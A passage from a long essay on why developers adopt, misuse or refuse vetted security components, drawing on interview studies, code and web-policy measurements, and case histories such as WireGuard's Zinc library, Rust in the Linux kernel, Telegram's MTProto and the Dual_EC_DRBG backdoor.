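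In *12 Angry Developers*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2021) studied why so many policies end up like this. They had difficulty recruiting participants. Emailing the contacts for leading websites that had a policy produced none, and neither did phoning web development companies. A LinkedIn advertisement drew 11 sign-ups, 10 of which appeared to be bots. Most of the 12 participants came through OWASP, a web security organisation. All of them had worked with these policies before, so the study could not have included a developer who had looked at the idea and rejected it outright.

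Ten of the 12 mentioned time or money as an obstacle. Eight complained that browsers handle policies differently, six that the framework they used could get in the way, and five that old code was full of scripts a strict policy would block. Half said security is often a secondary goal. One said a wrong policy can easily break a site, for instance by blocking a payment service that the developer forgot was used on only one page.

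Each participant then spent 45 minutes writing a policy for a small note-taking application. In the interviews they had mentioned scripts written into the page, but the trouble with small pieces of code attached to buttons emerged mainly during the task. The random number that worked for ordinary scripts didn't work for the code on buttons. Nobody had any reason to hide this obstacle, so people's accounts of why something is difficult can be incomplete even when they are honest.

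### Ignorance and low priority

Some developers go without a protection because they don't know it exists. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) examines 47 teams' entries in a competition to build secure devices around small chips, and reports interviews with 22 participants. Nineteen of them didn't know that the chip could keep ordinary code away from its most privileged functions. One said the team would probably have looked for the feature if they had heard of it.

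Only two of the 47 teams turned on stack canaries, a protection built into the compiler. The compiler places a known value in memory next to the address that a function will return to. If an attacker's oversized input overwrites the address, it will usually overwrite the value too, and the program stops when it finds the change. One participant described the team's philosophy as "just don't have any bugs, and then you don't have to have any mitigations". The same person said it "would have been fun" to write a version of stack canaries. That remark is the closest anyone in these studies comes to voicing a preference for home-made work, but the participant wrongly believed that ready-made stack canaries were not usually available on such devices.

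German software professionals talked more about cost and complexity. In *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 people from 12 companies, recruited through their own professional networks. The most frequent challenges were the complexity of security (12 mentions), constant change (8) and high costs (7). The question was about secure development in general, so these are not reasons for refusing any particular component. One manager did describe unspoken refusal, explaining that customers never say they don't need security, because "they are not that brave", but give new features a higher priority.

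### The stated reasons, sorted by explanation

The table sorts the reasons from these studies under the six explanations for refusal. Some reasons could fit more than one explanation, and the last column gives another possible interpretation. The figures come from different groups answering different questions, so they can't be used to rank the explanations.

| Explanation | Reasons that developers gave | What else these could mean |
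|---|---|---|
| Attitude bias | Code without bugs needs no further protection (one competitor) | A sensible use of limited time |
| Integration cost | Rust is unfamiliar (69%), hard to learn (50%) and hard to hire for (42%); old C code; scripts that a strict policy blocks; long setup of scanners | Dislike of change, put in terms that managers accept |
| Assurance cost | Immature tools; errors under radiation; warnings that someone has to check | More distrust than the component deserves |
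| Loss of control | Doubts about Rust's long-term support (29%); browsers and outside scripts that a website's developers can't change | The cost of adapting to other people's changes |
| Blame and liability | A wrong policy can break a working site | Ordinary concern for customers |
| Harm that falls on others | Security comes second to features (6 of 12 web developers, and some of the German interviewees) | Customers and managers who don't understand the risk |

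The integration cost row has by far the most entries. Even free components take work to use. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues, 2025) reports that libraries usually offer the security features developers need, but using them means writing and maintaining more security-critical code. The competitors who had never heard of a protection don't belong in any row.

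### How much the stated reasons can explain

The table probably gives too little weight to attitude, because people seldom say that they turned something down out of pride. Fulton and colleagues offered survey participants 13 objections to choose from and a box for others. About nine of the 13 concerned the effort of learning Rust or integrating it, and none mentioned pride, Rust's outside origin, blame or harm to users. The survey was therefore bound to find mostly objections about integration.

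In the researchers' defence, they had based the list on the interviews. Rust's advocates had good reason to think their colleagues were prejudiced, yet they mainly reported practical worries, which is some evidence that those worries were real. But advocates can only report what they heard. An engineer who has spent twenty years becoming the team's C++ expert may well dread being a beginner again, and will find it easier to tell a meeting that Rust programmers are hard to hire than to admit that.

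Such objections can be misleading. In the NASA study, resistance continued after managers had dealt with most of them. A common complaint may also have little effect on what people do, as Sojer and Henkel found with open-source developers' worries about losing control.

But many of the difficulties are real. Nachtigall and colleagues found the scanners' faults by using the scanners, and the programmers who struggled with CHERI hardware were willing and prepared. These studies may even understate the difficulties because of who took part. Someone who found it too hard to connect Rust to a million lines of C++ has probably left the Rust forums. Among the respondents to Fulton and colleagues' survey who used Rust for work, half mostly developed alone and about half were at companies with no more than 100 employees, which means few of them had to retrain a large department.

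These two biases have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either one. The work of integration is probably a serious obstacle, especially where there is a lot of old C code, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it accounts for 50% or 69% of refusals.

Matsakis describes a user research specialist's advice to ask people about a particular event, such as the last time an error message confused them, because asking directly for their opinions tends to produce speculation and the answers they think they ought to give. Interviewers could better learn why a team refuses components by asking about the last one it turned down, what objections people raised, and what happened after someone dealt with those objections. If a company hires two experienced Rust programmers and the team still says no, the difficulty of hiring was probably not the main reason.

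## What measurements of deployed code show

Engineers may misremember why they rejected a component, but their code still shows what they built or used instead. The most detailed study of such code is Hermann, Peldszus and Berger's *Security Is More Than a Library Call* (2026). They went through 2.1 million lines of Java by hand and marked every line that implemented or used a security function. A search for the names of known security libraries would have missed security code that developers had written themselves.

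### Nine Java systems read by hand

Hermann and his colleagues began with 467 popular Java projects on GitHub and narrowed them to 41 complete, maintained systems whose main purpose wasn't security. From these they picked nine of different kinds, including Hadoop (which stores and analyses large datasets), the web server Tomcat and the Signal messenger's server. Over about six months, Hermann marked 183,395 lines in 19,712 places and a second researcher reviewed the marking.

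A security function, such as generating secure random numbers, counts once however often a program performs it. Of 4,351 functions classified by origin, 30.8% were external, 43.1% were internal but built on external ones, and 26.0% were purely internal. In cryptography, 44.3% were external.

The developers relied more on outside code for more standard jobs. They took 93.1% of functions for block ciphers such as AES from outside, 99.4% of those for secure randomness, and all of those for detecting tampered messages. But 76.7% of the functions for ending idle login sessions were purely internal, as were 55.6% of those for deciding what each type of user may do. This supports Gaynor's remark that hardly anyone tries to design a rival to AES any more.

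Hermann and colleagues then sorted the 19,712 places in the code into four patterns:

| What the code does | All security code | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a security function written elsewhere in the project | 58.6% | 54.6% |
| Implements a function, either by combining several outside functions or without any | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Uses an outside function directly | 15.9% | 12.0% |
| Wraps a single outside function in a method of the project's own | 3.0% | 3.9% |

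A team can rely on outside cryptography throughout its program without any place in its code counting as direct use, so the 12% figure for direct use doesn't show that these developers rejected it. Suppose the hospital team writes one method that fetches a key through a key-management library and encrypts a record with Fernet, and then calls that method from 40 places in its program. The method combines two outside functions, so it falls in the second row, and the 40 calls fall in the first. None of these 41 places counts as direct use of an outside function, even though the team has fully adopted Fernet.

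Hermann and colleagues found that custom cryptographic code rarely implements an algorithm from scratch and mostly joins library calls together. The median custom piece was six to nine lines long, depending on the type of security function. Iceberg, a format for large data tables and one of the nine systems, has encryption code of this kind. It uses Java's built-in AES in a mode that also detects tampering. Iceberg's developers wrote the part that generates a fresh starting value for each message and packs it with the encrypted data.

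Together, though, they add up to a lot of code. Making, managing and revoking keys took more code than calling the ciphers. Tomcat has 29 files for its OpenSSL functions, one of which contains a single block of 5,213 lines. Hadoop checks users' identities with Kerberos, an established outside system, but its developers also built their own temporary passes, called delegation tokens, which appear in 418 files. So adopting a component often doesn't remove the need to build, and a team may still have to write thousands of lines around it.

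The high rate of outside use is weaker evidence of trust in strangers than it seems, because about 70% of the outside uses were of packages that come with Java, which developers get without choosing a supplier or installing anything. Hadoop, Tomcat and Signal's server also contain 86% of the marked lines, so the percentages mostly describe these three large programs. Hadoop and Tomcat provide more of their own security functions than some of the other systems, so a sample of ordinary business applications might well contain less home-made code.

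The 26% of functions that were purely internal can't all be refusals. Tomcat manages login sessions for the applications that run on it, so its developers have to write that part for others to use. Many permission rules depend on a project's own users and data, so no outside library could supply them in full. The other 74% could also include some refusals. If Iceberg's developers considered a ready-made recipe like Fernet and turned it down, their code would still count as built on an outside function, because it calls Java's AES. The Coding Horror team's code would have counted the same way, because the team passed over a vetted scheme but used a vetted cipher.

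### Adopted and misused

Developers can make many mistakes when they combine library calls. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), Egele, Brumley and colleagues scanned 11,748 apps from 2012 that used Android's encryption functions. For each call, their scanner traced the key and other inputs back to their sources. If they all came from fixed values in the code, the scanner reported a violation, because anyone who downloads an app can extract a key stored inside it. The scanner checked six rules, and 10,327 apps (88%) broke at least one.

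The most common fault was ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of a message identically, so an attacker can see which parts of the data repeat. Developers had asked for ECB by name in 2,000 apps. In another 5,656, nearly half of all the apps, they had asked only for a cipher such as AES, and Android's widely used default library used ECB by default. Experiments with programmers found the same insecure default in PyCrypto.

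Egele and colleagues also followed one open-source password manager through two years of changes. Its developer began with AES in ECB mode and put two random bytes in front of each password so that identical passwords would encrypt differently, but this protected only the first 14 bytes. The developer then switched to a better mode with a fixed starting value, and later made that value random but used an ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one. Each version was an improvement, and AES itself was sound throughout, but the developer kept designing the scheme around it although established methods of password-based encryption already existed.

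More recent scans have found as much misuse or more. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) found it in 88.1% of 936 open-source Java applications. Columbia University researchers ran 1,780 popular Android apps and found that every one broke at least one of 26 rules, according to SoS-VO's *Popular Android Apps Are Rife With Cryptographic Vulnerabilities*. These studies examined different programs, so they can't show whether developers are improving. Testing against more rules also catches more apps.

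An app can break a rule without putting anyone at risk, for example by using an outdated hash function to label cached pictures. The Columbia researchers took apart 28 of their apps by hand and found 14 open to attack, some only by an attacker who had already gained extra privileges on the phone, according to Help Net Security. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security scanners that read code without running it, and found that the flaws they detect are rarely exploitable. Misuse is clearly very common, but the share of apps that an attacker could break is probably well below 88%.

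### Flaws in libraries and flaws in their use

Records of reported flaws avoid some of this problem, because somebody thought each flaw serious enough to report. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 269 cryptographic flaws that entered a public database between January 2011 and May 2014. Of these, 46 (17%) were in cryptographic libraries, and the other 223 (83%) were in applications that used cryptography or should have used it.

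Lazar and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the 83% as misuse of libraries. In 79 of the 223 cases, the application sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it at all. The other 144, just over half of all the cases in the study, include 42 cases of inadequate checks on a website's certificate and 25 of keys written into the code. The pattern seems to have lasted. In *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), an analyst who reads new security advisories for the security firm Semgrep writes that in case after case the mathematics was sound but the code had skipped a check.

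Counting flaws also understates the harm libraries can do. One bug in GnuTLS, a library for secure connections, left hundreds of software packages broken for more than ten years, but it counts the same as a bug in one small application.

Lazar and colleagues included only flaws that the database labelled cryptographic, so they left out Heartbleed, which was a missing length check. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) covers all 312 flaws reported in eight widely used cryptographic libraries from 2010 to 2020. Of the flaws with a recorded type, only 27.2% were cryptographic, while 37.2% were errors in handling memory. Cryptographic errors made up only 11 of the 99 flaws rated most serious on the newer of two severity scales.

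The published version of the study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), found that memory errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the flaws in libraries written in C and C++. Part of the increase from the earlier version probably comes from the broader definition, which includes flaws that a memory error worsened but did not cause. Across all the libraries, 27.5% of flaws were in cryptographic design or implementation, and another 19.4% were side channels, which leak secrets through things like how long a calculation takes.

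Blessing and colleagues think their results support the old warning against writing one's own cryptography. On average, each thousand lines added to OpenSSL introduced about one flaw that was later reported. In the three libraries with good enough records, half of the flaws had been exploitable for more than four years before a fix came out. If specialists make this many mistakes, the hospital's programmers would probably do no better. But the study didn't measure any home-made code, and the comparison could be less one-sided than the warning suggests. A short scheme written in Python would avoid most memory errors, although its programmers could still reuse a starting value or leave the key in the code.

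Counts of reported flaws are also a poor way to choose between libraries. After Heartbleed, Google made BoringSSL, its own copy of OpenSSL with 70% of the code removed. At the time, OpenSSL contained 59 undiscovered flaws. Google's cuts eliminated 24 and left 35 in BoringSSL, yet the official database lists only one flaw for BoringSSL over the whole period, compared with 153 for OpenSSL. A team that relied on the database would conclude that BoringSSL was almost perfect, but the difference is largely in what people reported.

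### Web policies that don't block attacks

Outsiders can easily measure Content Security Policies because a site sends its policy to every visitor's browser. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) found 26,011 distinct policies in a Google index of about 106 billion pages and reported that 94.7% of them could be bypassed automatically. Of the sites with a policy, 99.3% got no protection from it against injected scripts. The 99.3% figure is less representative because about a million of the 1.7 million sites ran on one of five e-commerce systems and shared just a few policies.

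Some of these policies had other purposes, such as stopping other sites from displaying a page inside their own. Of the 22,425 that were in force and meant to control scripts, 88% contained the keyword "unsafe-inline", which lets injected scripts run, and had no nonce (the random number that marks a site's own scripts). This is widespread nominal adoption, although some sites may have been partway through rewriting their pages for a stricter policy.

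Only 2,437 policies had no such obvious hole, and Weichselbaum and colleagues could still bypass 51% of those, mostly because of the sites the policies allowed scripts from. Suppose the hospital's policy allows scripts from a popular analytics service. Some services have a web address that returns a script beginning with whatever function name the request contains. An attacker who can insert text into the hospital's page can make the page request a script from that address, with a malicious command in place of the function name. The browser runs the returned script because it comes from an allowed site.

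Of the 15 sites that policies most often trusted, 14 had an address or a library that attackers could exploit in a similar way. The typical policy trusted 12 sites, and the researchers could bypass almost 95% of policies of that length. The developers of the strict policies had made a real effort, so their failures are misuse rather than nominal adoption. But no developer can check everything a dozen other companies put on their servers. Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that the design was impractical and recommended nonces instead of lists of trusted sites.

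Two newer surveys give figures that seem to conflict. They are *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, and Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, which is based on a crawl of leading websites on 13 June 2026.

| Survey | Policies counted | Contain "unsafe-inline" | Contain a nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016 | Those with rules for scripts | 87% | 1% |
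| HTTP Archive, 2025 | Those with rules for scripts | 92% | About 20% |
| Report URI, June 2026 | All policies | 46.8% | 24.7% |

Many policies have no rules for scripts and so have no reason to contain "unsafe-inline", which means the 46.8% doesn't show that the problem has halved since 2016. The 92% is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it overstates the problem, because browsers can ignore "unsafe-inline" when a policy also has a nonce, and a site with both can still be protected. The rise in nonces from about 1% to about 20% is probably the best sign of progress, but most policies that try to control scripts still have no nonce, and the surveys didn't check whether sites used nonces correctly.

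Report URI sells a service for monitoring these policies, so it benefits if website owners think theirs are weak, but it publishes its data for others to check. It calls keeping "unsafe-inline" a rational choice for a team that doesn't know every script on its pages, because a wrong guess breaks the site. The web developers Roth and colleagues interviewed also feared breaking their sites.

The June crawl found a similar gap in email protection. A site's owner can publish a DMARC record, which specifies how other mail servers should handle messages that falsely claim to come from that site. Of 398,597 sites with such a record, 51.4% used a setting that monitors forgeries without requesting that they be blocked, so the record stops no forged mail. Monitoring is a sensible first step, and some of these owners may intend to start blocking later.

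### Code that isn't there

Outright refusals are hardest to count when a team goes without protection, because the scans have nothing to examine. Egele and colleagues downloaded 145,095 apps and began by excluding the ones that never called Android's encryption functions, about 90% of the total. Many of these presumably had nothing to protect. The developers of some others may have considered encryption and decided against it, but nobody knows how many. Similarly, 79% of the sites in the June 2026 crawl had no Content Security Policy, and the crawl doesn't record why.

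In Lazar and colleagues' study, 79 applications left data unencrypted, accounting for 29% of the reported cryptographic flaws. These cases are a little more informative, because someone evidently thought the data needed protection. Lazar and colleagues describe the usual error as forgetting to encrypt, but a database entry records only that the data was readable, so the developers could also have run out of time or judged the risk acceptable.

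Among teams that use a protective component, researchers have measured rates of misuse and nominal adoption that are often well over half. They have no comparable figure for how often teams refuse such a component. The nine Java systems suggest that large, well-maintained projects rarely refuse standard cryptography, at least when the language supplies it. Smaller teams, and teams that have to install a third-party package, may behave differently.

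A project's history can show more than a single scan, as with the password manager whose developer replaced one scheme after another. But if a team rejects a library in a meeting, the decision may leave no trace in any version of the program.

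## Case histories of adoption and refusal

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, argue about new code by email and, unlike most companies, keep the archives public. When they reject a component, anyone can read their objections, check which ones the proposer addressed, and see what the same developers did years later.

### A second cryptography library for Linux

In July 2018 Jason Donenfeld proposed adding WireGuard to the Linux kernel. WireGuard is his program for encrypting the traffic between computers. The kernel already had free, working cryptography code, known as the crypto API, but Donenfeld didn't want to use it. He asked the kernel's developers to accept his own library, Zinc, as well.

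Donenfeld complained mostly that the kernel's existing crypto API was hard to use. WireGuard's 2018 slides describe kernel code that only needed to encrypt a block of data in the most common way. With the crypto API, its programmers had to allocate memory once for each key and again for each encryption, and had to select the cipher by writing its name in a string. Donenfeld (2018), in *zinc: introduce minimal cryptography library*, adds that the old interface had led to many misuse bugs and made some developers hesitate to use cryptography at all. Zinc would give developers plain functions to call instead.

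Eric Biggers, another kernel developer, reviewed the first version within hours. Biggers (2018) called it great work but objected to much of it. The patch added more than 24,000 lines at once, which left reviewers no real chance to comment on each algorithm. It also duplicated two algorithms already in the kernel. Donenfeld had advertised formally verified code, which has a machine-checked proof that it computes the right result. But as far as Biggers could see, this applied only to the C versions of one algorithm, and Donenfeld had presumably edited even those. Biggers suggested dropping the name and putting the files in an ordinary directory, lib/crypto/.

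Ard Biesheuvel, who had written some of the code that Zinc would replace, objected that Donenfeld was adding large amounts of generated assembly code and had altered it without documenting the changes (Biesheuvel, 2018). Biesheuvel had earlier worked to get the kernel's changes into OpenSSL, so that the kernel could use OpenSSL's files unmodified and benefit from its reviewers. He also asked who would move all the kernel's other algorithms to Zinc, and why Donenfeld couldn't fix the existing interface instead.

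Most of these objections concern assurance and integration, and Donenfeld could answer several of them by doing more work. In the eighth version, in October 2018, he split the code into separate patches, kept the imported assembly apart from his own changes to it, and moved the two duplicated algorithms onto Zinc. He also changed what the name stood for, from "Zinc Is Not crypto/" to "Zinc Is Neat Crypto".

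The argument went on anyway, much of it about who would be in charge. Donenfeld wanted separate maintainers and higher standards. Weinberger (2018), another kernel developer, disliked the idea of two parallel systems and wanted Herbert Xu, who maintained the crypto API, to be in charge of both. In March 2019 Xu posted a version of Zinc that used the kernel's existing implementations. Biesheuvel was still complaining that Donenfeld wouldn't help fix the old interface, which Donenfeld (2019) denied.

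Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what goes into it, agreed with Donenfeld about the existing crypto API. Slashdot's *WireGuard VPN Is On Its Way To Linux* quotes him as "1000% with Jason on this". But in September 2019 the maintainer of the networking code decided that WireGuard could go into Linux only if it used that API. Donenfeld agreed to this in *WireGuard to port to existing Crypto API* (2019). He still thought the API had serious problems, but he expected others to convert WireGuard to it with or without him.

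His opponents also compromised. By November they had merged the first part of Zinc, without the name and some of the design decisions he liked, though Donenfeld thought he had got most of what he wanted. WireGuard came out as part of Linux 5.6 in March 2020 (Donenfeld, 2020, *WireGuard 1.0.0 for Linux 5.6 Released*).

The modified Zinc code went into lib/crypto/, the directory Biggers had suggested. Biggers now maintains it, with Biesheuvel and Donenfeld as co-maintainers. In his talk *Modernizing Kernel Cryptography*, Biggers (2026) compared the old API with the library on the routine job of computing an authentication code for a short message. The old API took 2,115 processor cycles, with only 38% of them spent on the main cryptographic calculation, while the library took 845. The guidance on the Linux kernel documentation's *Crypto library* page is now to use the library whenever possible.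 According to the log of an April 2026 merge in WireGuard's copy of the kernel source (2026), developers rebuilt more of the old API on top of the library, much as Donenfeld had planned.

In 2018, each side could have accused the other of not-invented-here bias, since Donenfeld refused the kernel's component and the maintainers refused his. He was evidently right about the interface. But the maintainers had good reason to refuse 24,000 lines in one piece, and they took much of the code once it came in smaller parts and under their own control. Those two changes happened together, so we can't separate their effects. Loss of control still seems to explain much of the refusal, since Donenfeld gained little by answering the technical objections first.

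### Rust in the kernel

The Linux kernel accepted experimental support for Rust in version 6.1, at the end of 2022. A useful hardware driver written in Rust has to call the kernel's existing C functions through bindings, which are layers of Rust code wrapped around the C. In January 2025 a developer posted bindings for direct memory access (DMA). DMA lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor, and almost every device needs it.

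Christoph Hellwig, who helped maintain the Linux kernel's DMA code, replied to a patch adding Rust abstractions for DMA mapping with "No rust code in kernel/dma, please". Corbet (2025), in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping*, points out that the patch put no code in that directory. When other developers pressed him, Hellwig said he had no interest in maintaining code in more than one language. Danilo Krummrich, one of the Rust developers, offered to have that group maintain the bindings. Hellwig refused this too, because he thought a second language of any kind would make Linux impossible to maintain.

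This case comes close to an experiment on the effect of integration work. If Hellwig had objected only to the extra work for himself, Krummrich's offer should have largely satisfied him. The offer didn't remove every burden. One developer noted that a Rust build problem had recently delayed other people's code, although Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, attributed that to the holidays. Hellwig's alternative was for every driver to carry its own copy of the bindings. This would have kept Rust at a distance from his code but increased the total work, since, as Corbet objects, developers would have to repair each copy separately whenever the DMA code changed.

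Torvalds treated the dispute as a question of control. In February, Hellwig (2025) complained in *Re: Rust kernel policy* that the Rust developers' policy page promised subsystems a choice while Torvalds was saying privately that he would overrule them. Two days later, Torvalds (2025) replied that Hellwig could ignore Rust completely. If he did, the Rust developers would have to repair their bindings whenever he changed the C code, but he would have no say over what they built. Torvalds wrote that a maintainer looks after the code and is "not in charge of who uses the end result and how."

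The developer who had asked Torvalds to step in welcomed the decision but argued that maintainers do have a veto over *how* other code uses their interface. This narrower control is easier to defend, since code that calls a function wrongly can corrupt memory that everyone shares.

Hellwig gave up his role as a DMA maintainer that month, and the bindings went into the kernel in the spring. In December 2025 the kernel's leading developers agreed at their annual summit that the experiment was over, and Ojeda (2025) submitted the patch, *rust: conclude the Rust experiment*, that removed the experimental label. Developers can now write new drivers in Rust with some confidence that it will stay in the kernel. Most of the kernel is still written in C, though, and maintainers who want nothing to do with Rust can keep ignoring it.

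Torvalds ruled that one person could no longer block other people's use of Rust, and the bindings were merged even though Hellwig had not changed his mind.

### Code with a proof

Some of the code that Donenfeld put into Zinc came from HACL*, a cryptography library from the French research institute Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers write each algorithm in a language called F*, together with a precise statement of what the algorithm should compute. A program checks the proof that the code matches this statement and can't read or write outside its memory. Another program then translates the code into C.

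The proof reduces the assurance work, because a company that takes the code doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. The company must still trust the specification and the tools that checked the code and translated it to C. The proof also doesn't help with the work of fitting the C code into an existing product.

Firefox was the first large product to use the HACL* library. In a 2017 post on Mozilla's security blog, *Verified cryptography for Firefox 57*, Benjamin Beurdouche described how Mozilla had replaced its code for Curve25519, an algorithm that a browser and a website use to agree on a key. Beurdouche worked with both Inria and Mozilla, so someone who knew the proofs did much of the integration alongside engineers who knew the browser. They started with this algorithm and added others in later versions. Mozilla's engineers also reviewed the generated C as they would any other contribution,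 so the HACL* team had to make it readable.

In Python's case, the process started with a bug that Nicky Mouha disclosed in October 2022 in the widely used code for SHA-3, a standard hash function. The bug had been there for more than ten years. An attacker who could get a program to hash several gigabytes of data in a particular way could make the program write outside its memory. The team that designed SHA-3 had written the code, and Python had sensibly copied it.

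Jonathan Protzenko, one of the HACL* developers, wrote to the Python project within weeks and proposed replacing all its built-in hash functions with verified ones. He and his colleagues then did most of the work, together with several Python maintainers. It took two and a half years, according to his 2025 post *15,000 lines of verified cryptography now in Python*. Python has to keep running when the computer is short of memory, so the HACL* developers had to extend their code to report failed memory requests. Some of Python's older test machines also couldn't compile the fastest versions. Python programs needed no changes after the switch, and a script could fetch new versions from HACL* automatically.

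The offer was free in both cases, and neither project seems to have resisted it on principle. Two and a half years is still a long time when the component has a proof, the recipients are willing and its makers do the work. A company that received the same files without the experts might reasonably have left them unused. The SHA-3 bug probably also helped, since it gave the maintainers a reason to replace code that had appeared to work.

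### Telegram and WhatsApp

The messaging service Telegram launched in August 2013 with MTProto, an encryption protocol its own team had designed. WhatsApp, a much larger rival, announced in November 2014 that it was adopting what became known as the Signal protocol, from a small non-commercial group called Open Whisper Systems. The group's developers spent the next year and a half helping WhatsApp's engineers build it in. By April 2016 the protocol protected the messages of more than a billion people.

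Cryptographers soon criticised Telegram's choice, and the early protocol gave them good reason. In a private chat, two phones agree on a secret number through Telegram's server, and a dishonest server can sit in the middle, agreeing on one secret, *K*₁, with Alice and a different one, *K*₂, with Bob. Users can catch this by comparing a picture made from their keys, because the pictures won't match. But Telegram had added an extra step in which each phone combined its secret with a number *n* from the server to get the final key, *K* ⊕ *n*. A dishonest server could therefore send Alice any *n*₁ and send Bob

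*n*₂ = *n*₁ ⊕ *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂, so that *K*₂ ⊕ *n*₂ = *K*₁ ⊕ *n*₁.

Both phones then had the same key, so the pictures matched, but the server could read everything. Telegram had added the extra step to protect phones with poor random number generators. A Russian programmer pointed out the flaw in December 2013, and Telegram removed the step and paid him $100,000.

Later analysts found less serious problems. Jakobsen and Orlandi showed in *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto* (2016) that an attacker could alter an encrypted message so that it still decrypted to the same text, which a modern scheme should prevent. They knew of no way to use this to read messages. Telegram revised the protocol in 2017. Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues examined the new version in *Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram* (2022) and found that an attacker on the network could change the order in which a user's messages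 reached the server, so that a "yes" meant for one question might seem to answer another. Their other attacks were mostly impractical, and one would have required sending billions of messages within minutes. They also proved that the central part of the protocol, with small changes, provides a secure channel, though the proof relies on assumptions that few people had studied. Telegram fixed the problems they reported.

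MTProto was weaker than it should have been, though better than its harshest critics expected. The academics worked hard to establish this, and they would have had less to do if Telegram had used a standard design. A team that designs its own protocol leaves some of the work of checking it to outsiders, if any care enough to do it, and few researchers would do it for the hospital team's encryption.

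Telegram is a less clear case of refusing a vetted component. The version of the Signal protocol that WhatsApp adopted did not exist in August 2013. The best-known older protocol worked badly on phones because both people had to be online at once. Telegram also stores ordinary chats on its servers so that users can open them on several devices, while the Signal protocol is designed to stop servers from reading messages. Telegram says it designed its own protocol for speed and reliability on weak mobile connections.

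Those reasons don't apply to the private chats, which are encrypted from phone to phone and could have moved to the Signal protocol at any time since 2014. By then Telegram had a working protocol and had publicly committed to it, and a competitor had chosen Signal's. Telegram may have refused because it was proud of its own work, didn't want to depend on a rival's supplier or wanted to avoid the effort of switching, but we can't tell which from its public statements.

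### Cryptography from the NSA

In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, published four approved methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the other three, so engineers had good reason to ignore it even before anyone suspected it.

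The method uses points on an elliptic curve, where a program can add two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor*, a working demonstration of the attack, explains that this is easy to do but very hard to reverse, so nobody who is given the points *P* and *Q* can feasibly find the number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. The standard fixes *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, outputs most of the digits of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ*, and uses the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

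NIST published *Q* without explaining where it came from. Whoever chose it could have picked *e* first and worked out a matching pair of points. That person could take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits to recover the point *sQ*, and multiply it by *e*:

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*.

This gives the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output, including encryption keys. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possibility in 2007 without accusing anyone of having done it.

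In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts that the documents described a $250-million-a-year programme that aimed, among other things, to insert vulnerabilities into commercial systems and influence standards. The newspapers gave the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. NIST told people to stop using it that month and later withdrew it. No outsider has produced *e*, the secret number that would let its holder predict the generator's output, so the case that the NSA planted a back door rests on the documents and the design. Most cryptographers regard it as settled.

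Engineers who had refused this free, government-approved component were right to do so. RSA Security had made it the default in a widely sold toolkit, so customers got it without choosing it. OpenSSL's developers had added it at a sponsor's request, but a bug in their version meant that it never worked, so they had adopted it in name only, which in this case protected people. Nobody noticed the bug until December 2013, which suggests that nobody had seriously tried to use the component.

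The scandal also increased suspicion of other NIST standards, above all the elliptic curves that much of the internet uses for signatures and key agreement. The NSA had also supplied these curves, which NIST published in 2000. To make each curve, a program ran a "seed", a string of 40 letters and digits, through a hash function and used the result to set the curve's parameters. Because nobody can steer a hash function towards a chosen result, this method was meant to show that the NSA hadn't hand-picked the curves. But the agency could have tried seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA did not explain the seeds.

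According to a story among cryptographers, an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves by hashing joke sentences, which he then forgot. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offered a prize to anyone who could find the sentences. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, using the company's AI model Claude, showed that the seeds came instead from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure himself and got the same seeds.

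The discovery limits how much cheating was possible. If the NSA could choose any of the roughly 63 million seconds in a two-year period as the starting time, and then take any of the first 16 suitable curves, it had about a billion (2³⁰) choices. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange had described a way to exploit hidden weaknesses that would have needed 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many. To find a weak curve in a billion tries, the NSA would have needed a weakness that affects at least about one curve in a billion, and researchers would probably have found one that common in 25 years. The procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda could find no good reason for the missing ones, but his estimate of 16 curves allows for them.

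Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, thinks the suspicion was reasonable given what the NSA had done with Dual_EC_DRBG. But Valsorda says it damaged confidence in sound cryptography, mainly among non-specialists, and Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that this kind of doubt erodes trust in internet infrastructure. Anthropic and Valsorda both say that most experts had already trusted the curves.

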